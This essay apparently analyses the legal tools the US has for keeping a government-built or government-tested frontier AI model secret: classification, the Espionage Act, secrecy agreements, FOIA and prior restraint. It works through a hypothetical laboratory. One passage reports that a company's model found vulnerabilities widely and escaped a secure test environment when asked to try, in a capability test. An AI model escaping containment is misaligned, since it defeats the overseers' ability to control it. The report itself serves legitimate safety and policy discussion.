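# Legal tools for keeping dual-use technology secret, and their limits

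## What would have to be kept secret, and from whom

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Standard examples are nuclear fission, strong encryption, rocket guidance and, more recently, large AI models. The United States has several legal tools for keeping such technology secret, which presidents and Congress created at different times for different problems. Presidents set the rules for classified information by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, protects nuclear information whether or not an official has marked it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose what a patent application describes. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software and know-how go abroad or, in some cases, to a foreigner inside the country.

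Congress has passed no comparable secrecy statute for AI. If the federal government built a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day) and wanted to keep it and the knowledge behind it from American companies and the public, it would have to rely on these older tools. Whether they would be enough would depend on what the government wanted to hide and whom it wanted to bind.

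### The parts of a model

The weights are files of learned numbers, also called parameters, that make up the working model together with the code to run them. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*. At two bytes each, a common way to store them, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Frontier models may well be larger, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their biggest systems.

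Companies already hide their training code, the software that produced the weights, without help from secrecy law. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with it as open source.

Techniques are the methods, data recipes and insights that a team needs to train a model. Some are written into the code, and many are simple enough to remember. Good techniques can make up for a model being much smaller. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its makers pruned, deduplicated and curated the training data. An engineer could probably explain the outline of such a recipe in a short conversation.

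Test results show what the model can do and where it fails, for example how often it manages to break into a computer network. Both adversaries and legislators would want to read them. The model's existence can also be a valuable secret, because rivals are more willing to spend money on something once they know it works. After the bombing of Hiroshima, physicists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was feasible. Outputs, meaning whatever the model writes or designs for its users, are hard to contain because a model is useless if nobody consults it. Other developers can also train a new model to imitate these outputs, which engineers call distillation.

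Most secrecy rules are meant to keep information from foreign governments, and they give American firms access if they have the right clearances. Keeping secrets from American industry is harder, because industry already holds most of the relevant knowledge. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb project, which the US government started and oversaw throughout, controlling the technology afterwards. Private companies built most of AI, and a government project would start by borrowing from them.

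### Copying and rediscovery

Two teams that follow the same training recipe end up with different model weights, even if their models behave much alike, because training usually starts from random numbers and runs through the data in shuffled order. Anyone who holds an exact copy of a developer's weights therefore got it, directly or through others, from the original. This makes secrecy rules easier to enforce, because possession of the copy is itself evidence of a leak. A government that locks up the files and monitors who accesses them has dealt with most of the problem of keeping the weights secret.

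A researcher who publishes a technique may have heard it from someone at the secret project or worked it out alone, and the paper will look the same either way. Someone who rediscovers a technique has broken no promise and taken nothing. So guarding the files isn't enough to keep a technique secret for long. A government must also either hope that nobody else finds it or stop the people who do from talking.

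Hoping that rivals won't make the same discovery has worked at least once. Around 1940, physicists in the United States, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite a good material for a reactor. The secret held because German scientists got the same measurement wrong. They turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the US government might restrict AI, takes the episode from Arvin Quist's history of classification.

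Mark and Scher also think the difference between weights and techniques matters under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They argue that the Amendment probably does not protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine, closer to compiled object code than to anything one person says to another. It probably does protect training algorithms, because people write, read and argue about them, although the protection may be weaker in a company than in a university. Their argument is by analogy and relies on *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case that they acknowledge is not binding precedent.

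### An invented case

Suppose the Energy Department pays for a frontier model and has one of its national laboratories train it. Universities, companies and nonprofit groups run sixteen of the department's seventeen laboratories under contract, so most of the people who build the model work for a contractor, not the government. The model writes software, reasons about chemistry and finds security holes in computer networks. It could help a hospital protect its systems or help a hostile intelligence service attack them. Officials want to keep everything about the model secret, including its weights and the fact that it exists, but five people make that difficult.

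- The employee is a research engineer at the laboratory. She knows the training recipe by heart, and a commercial AI company has offered her a job.
- The contractor company supplied engineers and some of the training code, and wants to use what it learned in its own products.
- The citizen has heard rumours of the project and files a records request for the weights, the code and the test results.
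- The private lab has had no contact with the project. Its researchers find one of the same techniques on their own and want to publish it.
- The journalist receives a leaked copy of the test results and wants to print them.

The contractor's position is fairly realistic. Teams funded under the Energy Department's current AI programme typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

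### What governments have built so far

No public evidence shows that any government has trained a frontier model of its own. Of Stanford HAI's 95 notable models, companies produced 87, companies working with universities 5, a university 1 and other organisations 2, and no government agency appears among the organisations in its charts. Epoch AI, a research group, picks those models by hand from publicly known ones, so a secret model would not be included. As far as the public can see, officials mostly buy AI models from companies. The Pentagon's AI portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, all commercial products (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The nearest real parallel to the invented case is at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. It is to focus on classified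 AI development and "advanced model capabilities" (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*), which could mean training a model or only adapting someone else's.

The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme that the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). So far it has produced a first cohort of 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026) and a platform that gives researchers access to existing frontier models. Officials demonstrated the platform in a recorded video in July 2026 (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The programme has not produced a frontier model. The one model it has announced, Genesis-Science-1, is nearly the reverse of the invented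 case, because a company, Arcee, secures the computing power and does the training instead of the state (Arcee, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). Argonne National Laboratory promises to release the weights and a technical report, and describes the training as still to come.

Some people want the state to do much more. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for this, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, but that this doesn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

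### Guarding files and forbidding speech

Officials in the hypothetical case could use two powers, which courts treat very differently. The first is control over information the government holds. It can lock up the files, choose who gets access, make employees and contractors sign secrecy agreements, and refuse requests for information. This power affects the employee, the contractor company and the citizen. The government can also try to forbid speech by people who never worked on the project and never promised to keep it secret, which it would have to do to silence the private lab and the journalist.

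In the Pentagon Papers affair of 1971, the government tried to use both powers over the same document. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence contractor, copied a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam and gave it to the press. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but a judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. The government also sued to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the study, but lost.

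An order of that kind is a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication, whereas a prosecution or libel suit comes afterwards. A publisher who faces prosecution can print first and raise a constitutional defense at trial, but one who defies an injunction generally cannot defend himself by arguing that the judge should never have issued it.

The leading early case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a court used it against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. He left narrow exceptions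 that would let the government block publication of, for example, the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops in wartime. Near could still be sued for libel over what he printed.

Forty years later, the government sought such an exception in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Supreme Court ruled against the government in a short unsigned opinion, repeating that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and finding that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. The opinion did not define what would meet that burden. Every justice also wrote separately, six concurring and three dissenting.

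The best-known test comes from one of those separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people, and FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study* correctly credits the wording to him. Of the other eight justices, only Byron White joined his opinion, but the test became influential because of how the others voted. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed practically no injunction against the press, and William Brennan would have allowed one only in something like wartime danger to a troopship at sea. Thurgood Marshall relied on Congress's refusal to give the executive this power. The three dissenters were willing to leave the restraints in place for the time being. An injunction therefore needed the votes of both Stewart and White, and lawyers have largely treated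 their phrase as the rule ever since.

The rule would be hard to meet for most of what the invented laboratory knows. A training technique does harm only after someone has gathered the chips and data and spent months using them, so it is hard to call the damage direct or immediate. The government would have a better argument about leaked weights that anyone could run the same day. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research in private hands would be a "classic" prior restraint (a government ban on publishing private speech) and presumptively unconstitutional, even though they think such a scheme is sound policy. The government has overcome this presumption before, most famously in 1979, when a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

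None of this helps the citizen, who wants the government to hand something over. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a San Francisco broadcaster asked to film inside a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself, and the sheriff refused. The Court sided with the sheriff by four votes to three, on the ground that the First Amendment gives neither the press nor the public a general right to information that the government controls. Stewart cast the fourth vote, consistent with his 1971 opinion, which described protecting defence secrets as the executive's own responsibility. The Court made an exception for criminal trials in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), but it repeated the general rule without dissent in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). To get the laboratory's test results, the citizen has to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, and Congress decides what that act exempts.

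## Classifying what the government owns or controls

Most official secrets in the United States depend on one presidential order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually called Executive Order 13526. Barack Obama signed it, and it still set the rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). That document comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. Congress did not write these rules, so a president can change them alone, including the limits they contain.

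### What an official needs before classifying

An official may classify information only when four conditions hold, one of which is that the official has the authority to do so. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials whom the President designates, and government officials to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing can make something secret for the first time. No contractor's employee has this power, which rules out most of the invented laboratory's staff. If the research engineer writes something she thinks should be secret, she must protect it and send it to the Energy Department, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

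Most people who mark documents as classified don't decide what is secret. Agencies write classification guides that list which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and for how long, and staff copy the right marking onto whatever they produce. The order calls this derivative classification, and its definition includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. A model trained on classified documents probably fits that definition, because its weights can hold some of the information in them. Laboratory staff would then mark the weights without a new decision. A model trained on public data becomes classified only if an authorised official decides that it is secret.

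The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Obama's order does not define "control," but the ISOO rules that implement it do. eCFR's *Reporting and Definitions*, from the online edition of federal regulations, defines control as the authority of "the agency that originates information" to regulate access to that information. An agency that only receives a company's file did not originate it, and so does not control it in this sense. The private lab's work meets none of these conditions. The order even defines "information" as knowledge that meets one of them, so the lab's discovery falls outside its scope, however dangerous officials think it is.

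Information can be classified only if it falls into at least one of eight categories, which include military plans and weapons systems, intelligence activities and cryptology, foreign relations, safeguards for nuclear materials, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The two most useful for an AI model are "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. National security here means national defence or foreign relations, so a technology's commercial importance alone isn't enough.

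Finally, the official must judge that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level is Confidential for expected damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify should not do so. This standard is far lower than Justice Stewart's test for stopping a newspaper from publishing, which makes sense because classification governs only how the government treats its own information.

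### Limits on the power

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans all depend on motive. The Energy Department does not break the rule on competition if it classifies the training recipe to keep it from foreign intelligence services and American AI companies lose out as a result. It would break the rule if it classified the recipe to preserve the contractor's lead over its rivals. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart, because the official only has to cite the category as the reason on the document.

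It is also hard to get a court to review a classification. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and judges examine whether a classification is proper mainly when someone sues for the records. The system has more internal checks. People with access to the information may challenge its classification without reprisal, and the ISOO director can require an agency to declassify information, subject to appeal to the President. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently misclassify information face the same range of sanctions as officials who leak it.

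Basic scientific research is protected from classification only if it is "not clearly related to the national security". Little about the invented model would qualify. Studies of why neural networks generalise might count as basic science, but a recipe for training a system to break into computer networks is engineering clearly connected to defence.

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, covers more research but gives it less protection. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting Western science, and some wanted to restrict unclassified university work. The directive made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, not proprietary research or industrial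 development, design and production. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies are to classify it. They may not restrict unclassified results in other ways unless a statute provides for it.

The Energy Department could comply with NSDD-189 by classifying the project before it signs the contract. It could not easily leave the project unclassified and press the laboratory's researchers not to publish. It is doubtful anyway that training a frontier model counts as fundamental research, because the definition depends on whether researchers ordinarily publish their results. Since most developers now withhold their training code, the government could argue that this work is closer to proprietary development. A university group that regularly publishes its training methods would have a stronger claim to be doing fundamental research.

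Classification under the order also has a time limit. The official must name a date or event that ends it. If no earlier one can be determined, the limit is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The only exceptions at this stage are information that would reveal a confidential human source and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Records of permanent historical value are then declassified automatically on 31 December of the year 25 years after their origin, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. For a model trained in 2027, that would be the end of 2052.

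Agency heads can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule on nine grounds. Some could apply to an AI model: information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, impair American cryptologic systems, impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon, or reveal current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. A general training recipe would probably meet none of them unless the military had built the model into a weapon. Most exempt records lose their protection after 50 years, and an agency needs an appeals panel's approval to keep records classified beyond 75. Records that archivists do not think worth keeping permanently can stay secret until the agency destroys them, and this may happen to many weight files.

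Twenty-five years is a very long time in AI. The transformer, the design on which today's large language models depend, was introduced only in 2017. Information can be released earlier because officials must declassify it as soon as it stops meeting the conditions for classification, but a leak doesn't automatically trigger this. If the private lab independently developed and published the same technique, the Energy Department would have to consider whether releasing its own version could still cause damage. It might conclude that even confirming what the government uses would be harmful.

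Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document and can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decisions only the President can overturn. The wait may be long, as the panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending in August 2026, according to ISOO. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

### Applying the conditions to a civilian model

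A civilian purpose does not rule out classification, since the order's conditions concern who produced the information and what its disclosure would do. The weights are the easiest part of the hypothetical model to classify. The contractor produced them for the government, they can be used to attack computer networks, and an official could easily describe the damage from disclosure, because a hostile intelligence service could run the model within days of stealing it. Marking the weights would be slightly awkward. Officials must mark which portions of a classified document are secret, but nobody can identify the parameters that store the dangerous skill, so the whole file would have to carry one marking.

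The contractor company's code is harder to deal with. Code that its engineers write under the contract is "produced for" the government. The order treats ownership and production as alternatives, so the Energy Department could classify that code even if the company owns the resulting invention. Code that the company wrote earlier and brought to the project has no such tie to the government. The company could keep selling the earlier code but could not disclose the modified version, although the two might differ by a few hundred lines.

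Techniques are difficult to classify because an official would have to show damage by explaining what an adversary gains from learning a method that several companies may already use. That explanation is plausible for a method that cuts the cost of training tenfold and that nobody else has found, but weak for a standard way of removing duplicates from training data. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard and that they do not reveal separately. A complete recipe might therefore be secret even if every step in it has been published. The engineer could then discuss each step with anyone, but not the choice and order of steps that made the laboratory's run succeed.

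Test results divide in much the same way. A list of unpatched security holes that the model found in hospital software should clearly be secret, at least until someone fixes them, but its scores on a public chemistry exam should not be unless they show that the model can help with weapons. Officials could also classify the model's existence, as the government did from 1961 until 1992 with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites. The Secretary of Energy can also create a special access program, with tighter rules than usual, but only if the threat is exceptional and the group of people with access is reasonably small.

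The need-to-know requirement makes it hard to classify a model meant for civilian use. A person must have a "need-to-know" to see classified information, and the order ties this to performing "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A hospital's security team normally has no such function, so it could not receive the weights. Officials could run the model on government computers and give the hospital only the answers, but someone would first have to decide that the answers were unclassified, and each answer would give outsiders a little more material for imitating the model. The model's existence would probably not stay secret by the time a hundred hospitals were using it.

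### Clearances and promises

Classification by itself binds people inside the government and those who work for it. The sanctions in the order apply to officers and employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. Anyone else is bound only if they have promised secrecy or a criminal statute applies.

A person needs three things to see classified information: a clearance (an official finding that she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base. Clearances normally go only to citizens, though some foreigners with special expertise can get limited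 access. This is a serious drawback for an AI laboratory, since many of the field's best researchers are not Americans.

Companies that do classified work must hold a facility clearance, report security breaches, and deal with foreign ownership or influence to the government's satisfaction. A company that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and with it the contract, and since 1999 the Energy Department has also had the power to fine many of its contractors for security violations. These rules don't stop the company from selling AI products, but engineers who have worked on the secret model return to commercial teams knowing which experiments failed. It is hard for them to forget that, or for anyone to check whether they have used it.

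The standard nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, applies to knowledge in people's heads. It covers "marked or unmarked classified information, including oral communications", and the obligation continues after the job ends unless the government releases the signer from it. The research engineer may take the commercial job, because nothing in the form forbids her to work for a competitor. She may not describe the classified parts of the recipe to her new colleagues or write them into the company's training code. She may still use what she learned at university or from published papers.

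The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA, he agreed to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication. After leaving, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but the Court still ruled against him, six to three, without hearing oral argument. It held that he had breached a position of trust and placed his earnings from the book in a constructive trust, which required him to give the profits to the government. It also left in force an order that he submit future writing for review.

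Snepp lost even though his material was unclassified, because his contract covered all writing about the agency. Standard Form 312 is narrower. It requires a signer who is unsure whether something is classified to check before disclosing it, but it does not require her to submit everything she writes for review. Staff who handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra controls, sign a stricter form that does include prepublication review. If the Energy Department wanted similar control over what its engineers publish, it would have to require prepublication review in their agreements before they saw the model.

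In *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), five years before *Snepp*, a federal appeals court decided how much deference reviewers deserve. Victor Marchetti, formerly of the CIA, and John Marks, formerly of the State Department, joined their publisher in challenging the CIA over 168 deletions from their book *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The trial judge accepted only a small fraction of the deletions because he required proof that an official had classified each item. The appeals court found that too demanding. It presumed that officials had done their duty, so it treated information in a properly classified document as classified without requiring evidence of a separate decision on each fact.

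*Knopf* also held that, for people who promised secrecy, information from a classified source does not enter the public domain until the government officially discloses it, even if it is already in circulation. The judges reasoned that press speculation carries less weight than a statement by "one in a position to know of it officially". The research engineer could therefore break her promise by telling a conference audience that the government's model uses a certain technique, even after the private lab has published the same technique.

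Critics argue that the review system delays books for months and favours officials who are friendly to the agency. Five former officials made these complaints in a lawsuit, but the same appeals court rejected their First Amendment challenge in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), treating the system as a reasonable condition of access to secrets. People who signed secrecy agreements therefore have little basis for challenging review. The private lab's researchers signed no such agreement, so neither *Snepp* nor *Knopf* lets the government restrict what they publish.

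### The Espionage Act

Congress has never made every leak of classified information a crime. It passed a bill in 2000 that would have come close, but Bill Clinton vetoed it. Prosecutors mostly rely on section 793 of the federal criminal code, which comes from the Espionage Act of 1917. The section applies to information "relating to the national defense" and doesn't mention classification. Anyone who has such information and wilfully gives it to someone not entitled to receive it, or wilfully keeps it and fails to hand it back to the proper official, faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. Judges have generally required proof that the government held the information closely and that disclosure could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

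This statute also treats weights and techniques differently. Courts have usually held that when the charge concerns intangible "information", rather than a document or another object, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. So a person who took the weights on a drive would be easier to convict than an engineer who described the techniques in conversation. In either case, prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that the model relates to national defence. The Supreme Court read that phrase broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), to include activities of national preparedness. A system that can attack computer networks seems to fit that reading, though a hospital scheduling tool would not.

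Section 798, which Congress added in 1950, is more precise. It expressly forbids publishing classified information, but only if it concerns codes, cryptographic systems or the interception of communications. It would apply if the model's test results showed how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, uses the model to break ciphers. It would not apply to most of the invented laboratory's work.

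Section 793 contains no exception for the press, so the journalist who holds the leaked test results may already have broken the law by keeping them, even before publishing them. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White pointed out that newspapers might still be prosecuted after publication even if courts could not block it in advance. Yet no American jury has convicted a reporter under the Espionage Act for publishing a leak. Prosecutors have usually charged the source. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, was convicted in 1985, and the magazine was not charged.

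Two later prosecutions came closer to targeting the press. In 2005 the Justice Department indicted two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group who had passed on secrets they heard from an official. It dropped the case in 2009, after the judge required strong proof of their intent. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information, so no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protected him. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern because he had no part in the recording. That call contained no defence secrets, however. The journalist in the hypothetical case could probably print the results without going to prison, particularly if they exposed a danger to the public, but her lawyer could not guarantee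 it.

### Secret tests of private models

The order's requirement of a government tie matters in practice for the government's current scheme for testing frontier models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was skilled at finding security holes. In June the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, directed the NSA and other agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity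 directives* (2026), citing the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The benchmarks easily meet the conditions for classification. Government agencies write the questions and record the scores, the subject is the capabilities of systems, and an official could argue that publication would show attackers which models to steal and show developers how to stay just under the threshold. A model that a company lends to the NSA for testing still belongs to the company, and it was not made by the NSA or for the government. Executive Order 14409 also requires confidentiality and protection for the developer's intellectual property, and a separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal officials who reveal company secrets without authority. These rules restrict disclosure by the government but do not require the developer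 to keep the model secret.

As a result, two documents about the same model can have different legal status. Anthropic's published account of Mythos Preview is still on the web. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts from it that the model found vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser, and escaped from a secure test environment when asked to try. If NSA testers reached the same conclusions, their report could be classified Secret while Anthropic's remained public. The NSA could share its report with Anthropic's engineers if they obtained clearances and signed agreements not to disclose what they learned from it. The engineers could still publish their own findings, though a cautious lawyer might ask them not to.

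The government learns a good deal about private techniques in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests, and warns that collecting such details in federal systems creates a target for thieves. Officials could classify their own analysis of what they learn, but the technique would still belong to the company, which could publish it.

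People disagree about whether the security case justifies all of the secrecy. The benchmarks are classified under Executive Order 14409, but the order doesn't describe the voluntary framework for developers as classified. Semafor reported in August that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release its details. Unless an authorised official has classified the framework, the White House has chosen not to publish it, and company staff who have read it are bound only by whatever confidentiality they agreed to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished as of 13 October 2026. Anyone who wants to see it would have to file a records request.

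Semafor's columnist defended some of the secrecy because early knowledge of a model's abilities helps the government with cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable argument for hiding scores and test questions, but a poor one for hiding the rules that companies are supposed to follow. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades export rules published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the length and outcome of each review, and classify only specific technical findings. She also notes reports that the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop issuing public assessments.

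The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, goes further, arguing that the programme is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after Executive Order 14409, and that OpenAI soon after limited the launch of its own model at the government's request. If that is right, the pressure on companies comes from export law and their wish to stay on good terms with the administration. Classification gives the government no power to delay the release of a private model, and the order itself rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or preclearance.

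A model that the government builds for itself would be in a different position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, directs agencies to prefer adapting commercial or open-source AI, but allows them to develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It directs the Secretary of Energy to develop AI capabilities for national security missions through the Genesis Mission. It also directs agencies to plan computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and to write testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". An Energy Department model built on these instructions would have a documented connection to national defence from the start, which would make it much easier to classify than the purely scientific projects that the programme has funded so far. The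 memorandum also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and people without clearances cannot know whether it deals with models that agencies train themselves.

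## Freedom of information requests for a government model

A citizen's request for a federal laboratory's files falls under the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966. Anyone, including a foreigner, may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, and must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The judge then reviews the decision afresh, and the agency must justify it.

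In practice, agencies often miss the deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

An agency can't require a requester to keep a released record private, and once people have requested the record three times, the agency must post it online. Intelligence agencies are not allowed to answer requests from foreign governments, but an ordinary requester can pass the file to anyone. Giving a requester the model's weights would therefore amount to publishing them.

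### Whether weights are an agency record

The act covers only agency records. In the leading case on what counts as one, *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher of tax news asked the Justice Department for the tax decisions that the department had received from trial courts as a party to the cases. The department replied that judges had written the decisions and that anyone could get them from the courts. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher, eight to one. It held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document if the document has "come into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties".

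Weights stored on the Energy Department's own computers would easily pass this test, but in the invented case a contractor runs the laboratory and may hold the only copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors who disputed a federally funded study of diabetes treatments asked the government for the raw data. The researchers, who were private grantees, had kept the data, and the government had never used its right to obtain them. The Court held, seven to two, that data a grantee produces and holds are not agency records unless the agency actually obtains them.

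The Energy Department could try to use *Forsham* by leaving the weights on the contractor's machines. That would probably fail, because *Forsham* concerned a grant, which supports the recipient's own research, whereas a contract buys work for the government. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a federal appeals court in Washington treated data tapes from a smoking survey as agency records even though a contractor held them, because the health department had supervised the work so closely. The Energy Department's regulations also commit it to releasing contractor-held records that the contract makes government property, unless an exemption applies. Its laboratory contracts generally make records produced in the work government property, but they list exceptions, some of which concern technology transfer, so the contractor could argue that one of them covers the weights.

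A harder question is whether a file of numbers is a "record" at all. In *SDC Development Corp. v. Mathews* (1976), a company sought the computer tapes of a medical literature database for the cost of copying, though the National Library of Medicine sold them to subscribers. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the company. It saw the tapes as library reference material that revealed nothing about the agency's structure, operation or decisions, and it didn't want the act to undercut the power Congress gave the library to charge for them. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a California trial judge applied similar reasoning to video-conferencing software that a contractor developed at one of the department's laboratories. The judge also found that the department did not control the software.

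Weights resemble that software in some ways. People use a general-purpose model as a tool, and a laboratory might want to license it, as the library did with its tapes. But *Tax Analysts* weakens both rulings, because the Supreme Court treated court decisions as agency records even though they reveal little about how the Justice Department works. Congress also amended the act in 1996 so that a record includes information "in any format, including an electronic format". A Washington trial judge had already distinguished *SDC* in *Cleary, Gottlieb v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1993), holding that programs were records because officials had written them for a particular study and their design reflected how the study worked.

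A government model might reveal even more about its makers. Anyone with the weights could test which requests the model refuses and whether it favours certain groups, which matters a great deal if officials use it to decide who gets a benefit. The citizen would have a reasonable chance of winning this point. His chance would be better in Washington, where the act always allows him to sue, than in California, where *SDC* still binds trial judges.

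The training documents raise no such difficulty. Laboratory notebooks, lists of data sources, training code comments and test reports record what people did, much like any other office file. A written technique is therefore easier to request than the weights. However, the act covers only records that already exist, so a requester can't make an engineer write down a recipe she has only memorised.

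### The exemptions

The first exemption covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. If the Energy Department followed the order when it classified the weights, the request for them will almost certainly fail. The department can also refuse to say whether it has a model, which is known as a Glomar response. It can no longer do this once the government has officially acknowledged that the department has one.

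An agency can still classify information after receiving a request for it, as long as the information has not already been disclosed to the public under proper authority. Executive Order 13526 then requires the agency to classify document by document, with the personal participation or direction of the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official.

The third exemption covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. Restricted Data, the nuclear category, falls under it. So does information about the NSA's activities, under a 1959 law that doesn't depend on classification. If the NSA had trained the hypothetical model, the agency could withhold nearly everything about it without defending a classification decision. A statute passed since late October 2009 qualifies only if it names this exemption.

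The most important statute for military technology is section 130 of title 10 of the United States Code. It lets the Secretary of Defense withhold technical data with a military or space application if nobody may lawfully export the data without a licence or other approval. Technical data includes computer software that someone could use or adapt to design, produce or operate military equipment. A model that guides drones would probably fit this definition, but a general-purpose model would be more doubtful, and the Pentagon would also have to show that export law restricts it.

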